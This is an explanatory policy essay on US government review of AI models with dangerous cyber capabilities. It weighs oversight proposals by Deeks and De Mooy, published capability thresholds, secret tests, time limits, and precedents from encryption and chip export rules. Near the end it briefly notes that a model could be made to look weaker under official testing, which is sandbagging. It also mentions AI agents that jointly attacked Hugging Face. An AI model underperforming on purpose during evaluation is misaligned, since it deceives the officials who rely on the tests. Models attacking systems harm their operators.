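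Deeks writes mainly about the government's own use of AI, such as choosing military targets or identifying suspects. Her argument partly applies to reviews of commercial models too. An NSA tester may be able to show that a model broke into a system but not know what it would do in other conditions. A senator who reads the test result needs help to judge whether it justified a ban. The testing centre has staff who could give that help, so moving the centre closer to the White House could weaken congressional oversight as well as public reporting.

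In a 2023 Lawfare article, Deeks proposed treating high-risk uses of AI in national security somewhat like covert action. By law, the president must approve each covert action in a written finding and report it to the congressional intelligence committees. A similar rule for AI models would require the president to sign any government restriction on a model's release and send Congress the reasons. The president would then be clearly responsible for the decision, whereas responsibility is hard to establish when a decision emerges from disputes among advisers. The public would still know nothing unless Congress also required an unclassified version.

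Deeks has also written about less formal "secrecy surrogates", such as technology companies and state and local officials, who come across secret government activity and may resist or reveal it. OpenAI is a good example, because the public learned of the government's request about GPT-5.6 partly from the company's announcement. But a company that needs the same officials to approve its next model has a reason to keep quiet, so this check weakens as the government puts more pressure on the company.

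### Publishing the thresholds and hiding the tests

De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, accepts that the government should review models with dangerous cyber capabilities before release. She would keep the test methods classified and publish most of the rest:

- **Thresholds.** Officials would publish the categories of capability that trigger a review and the standard of evidence, so that a developer could predict before the end of training whether its model was covered.
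- **Time limits.** If the maximum period expired, the developer could release the model unless the government invoked a specific legal power.
- **Outcomes.** Each review would end in one of five decisions, from permission to proceed to a restriction under a named law, with written reasons and a right of appeal.
- **Access.** The government would publish its criteria for choosing early users. De Mooy puts their number at roughly 100 organisations.
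- **Statistics.** The public would get annual figures on the number, length and results of reviews, and prompt notice of any restriction.

Officials who failed to report would have to notify an inspector general or Congress, and repeated failures could end the programme unless Congress renewed it. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* makes similar recommendations. It also proposes that the government define how severe a danger must be to count as an emergency rather than a fault the developer can repair, and how much notice a company gets before an order takes effect.

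De Mooy's precedent is the export rules for encryption, under which the government publishes a threshold but keeps its own methods of assessment secret. One basic American threshold is a key length of 56 bits. A company can check this number in seconds, and publishing it doesn't reveal how the NSA breaks codes. The number also has an exact meaning, since each additional bit doubles the number of possible keys. There are 65,536 (2^16) times as many possible 56-bit keys as 40-bit keys, which exporters often had to use in the 1990s.

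The encryption rules also support her position on time limits. For some products, an exporter sends the technical details to the Commerce Department and the NSA and may begin many sales 30 days later unless officials object. Days when officials have the request on hold, for example because they need more information, don't count, so a company can't win approval by stalling. Officials have therefore reviewed sensitive products with the NSA's help, under public rules that favour the company by default.

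AI has no equivalent of key length. Computing power is easy to measure but a poor guide to danger, and De Mooy would use it only as a first screen before tests of what the model can do. A capability threshold has to describe an ability, such as finding and exploiting an unknown flaw in widely used software without human help. Developers could disagree about whether a model had done so, or how much human help was too much. The order lets a developer ask for a determination, which would settle doubtful cases but leave the final interpretation to the NSA.

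Companies can also design products to stay just below a published limit. After the United States limited exports of advanced chips to China in October 2022, Nvidia sold a version there that was just below the limits, and officials tightened them a year later. To meet export limits on encryption, companies built deliberately weak versions, and in 2015 researchers found that attackers could still force many websites to use them.

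A capability threshold would be somewhat harder to exploit if the tests stayed secret, because developers could not train a model to fail questions they had never seen. De Mooy's combination therefore suits AI better than chips, whose buyers need to know the exact performance. But a developer could avoid looking for a dangerous capability, or make its model look weaker than it is when officials test it. The government would also need to test models that developers don't volunteer.

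Publishing the categories might show an adversary which capabilities worry American officials. The order already shows that they are worried about cyberattacks, so a careful description would add little. Statistics would reveal more, because if officials reviewed six models in a year and restricted one, journalists could probably work out which. De Mooy would announce a restriction anyway, and customers would notice a missing product, so only the evidence behind the decision would stay secret.

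Her default in favour of release is riskier. If a model were dangerous and the review ran late, the government would need a legal power to stop its release. Export controls cover foreigners' access but were not designed to keep a model from Americans. The Center for American Progress proposes that Congress create a temporary power to restrict a model, with compulsory disclosure and court review. This would bring the system closer to licensing, but developers would know the rules and be able to appeal.

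The administration could publish the thresholds and statistics without any new law. A dependable right of appeal would need a statute, because the order disclaims any enforceable rights and a later White House could withdraw a promise made under it. Even with a statute, reviewing models one at a time could miss dangers that arise when many AI agents work together, a gap De Mooy acknowledges. A threshold based on what a single agent can do might not have captured what the agents that attacked Hugging Face did as a group.
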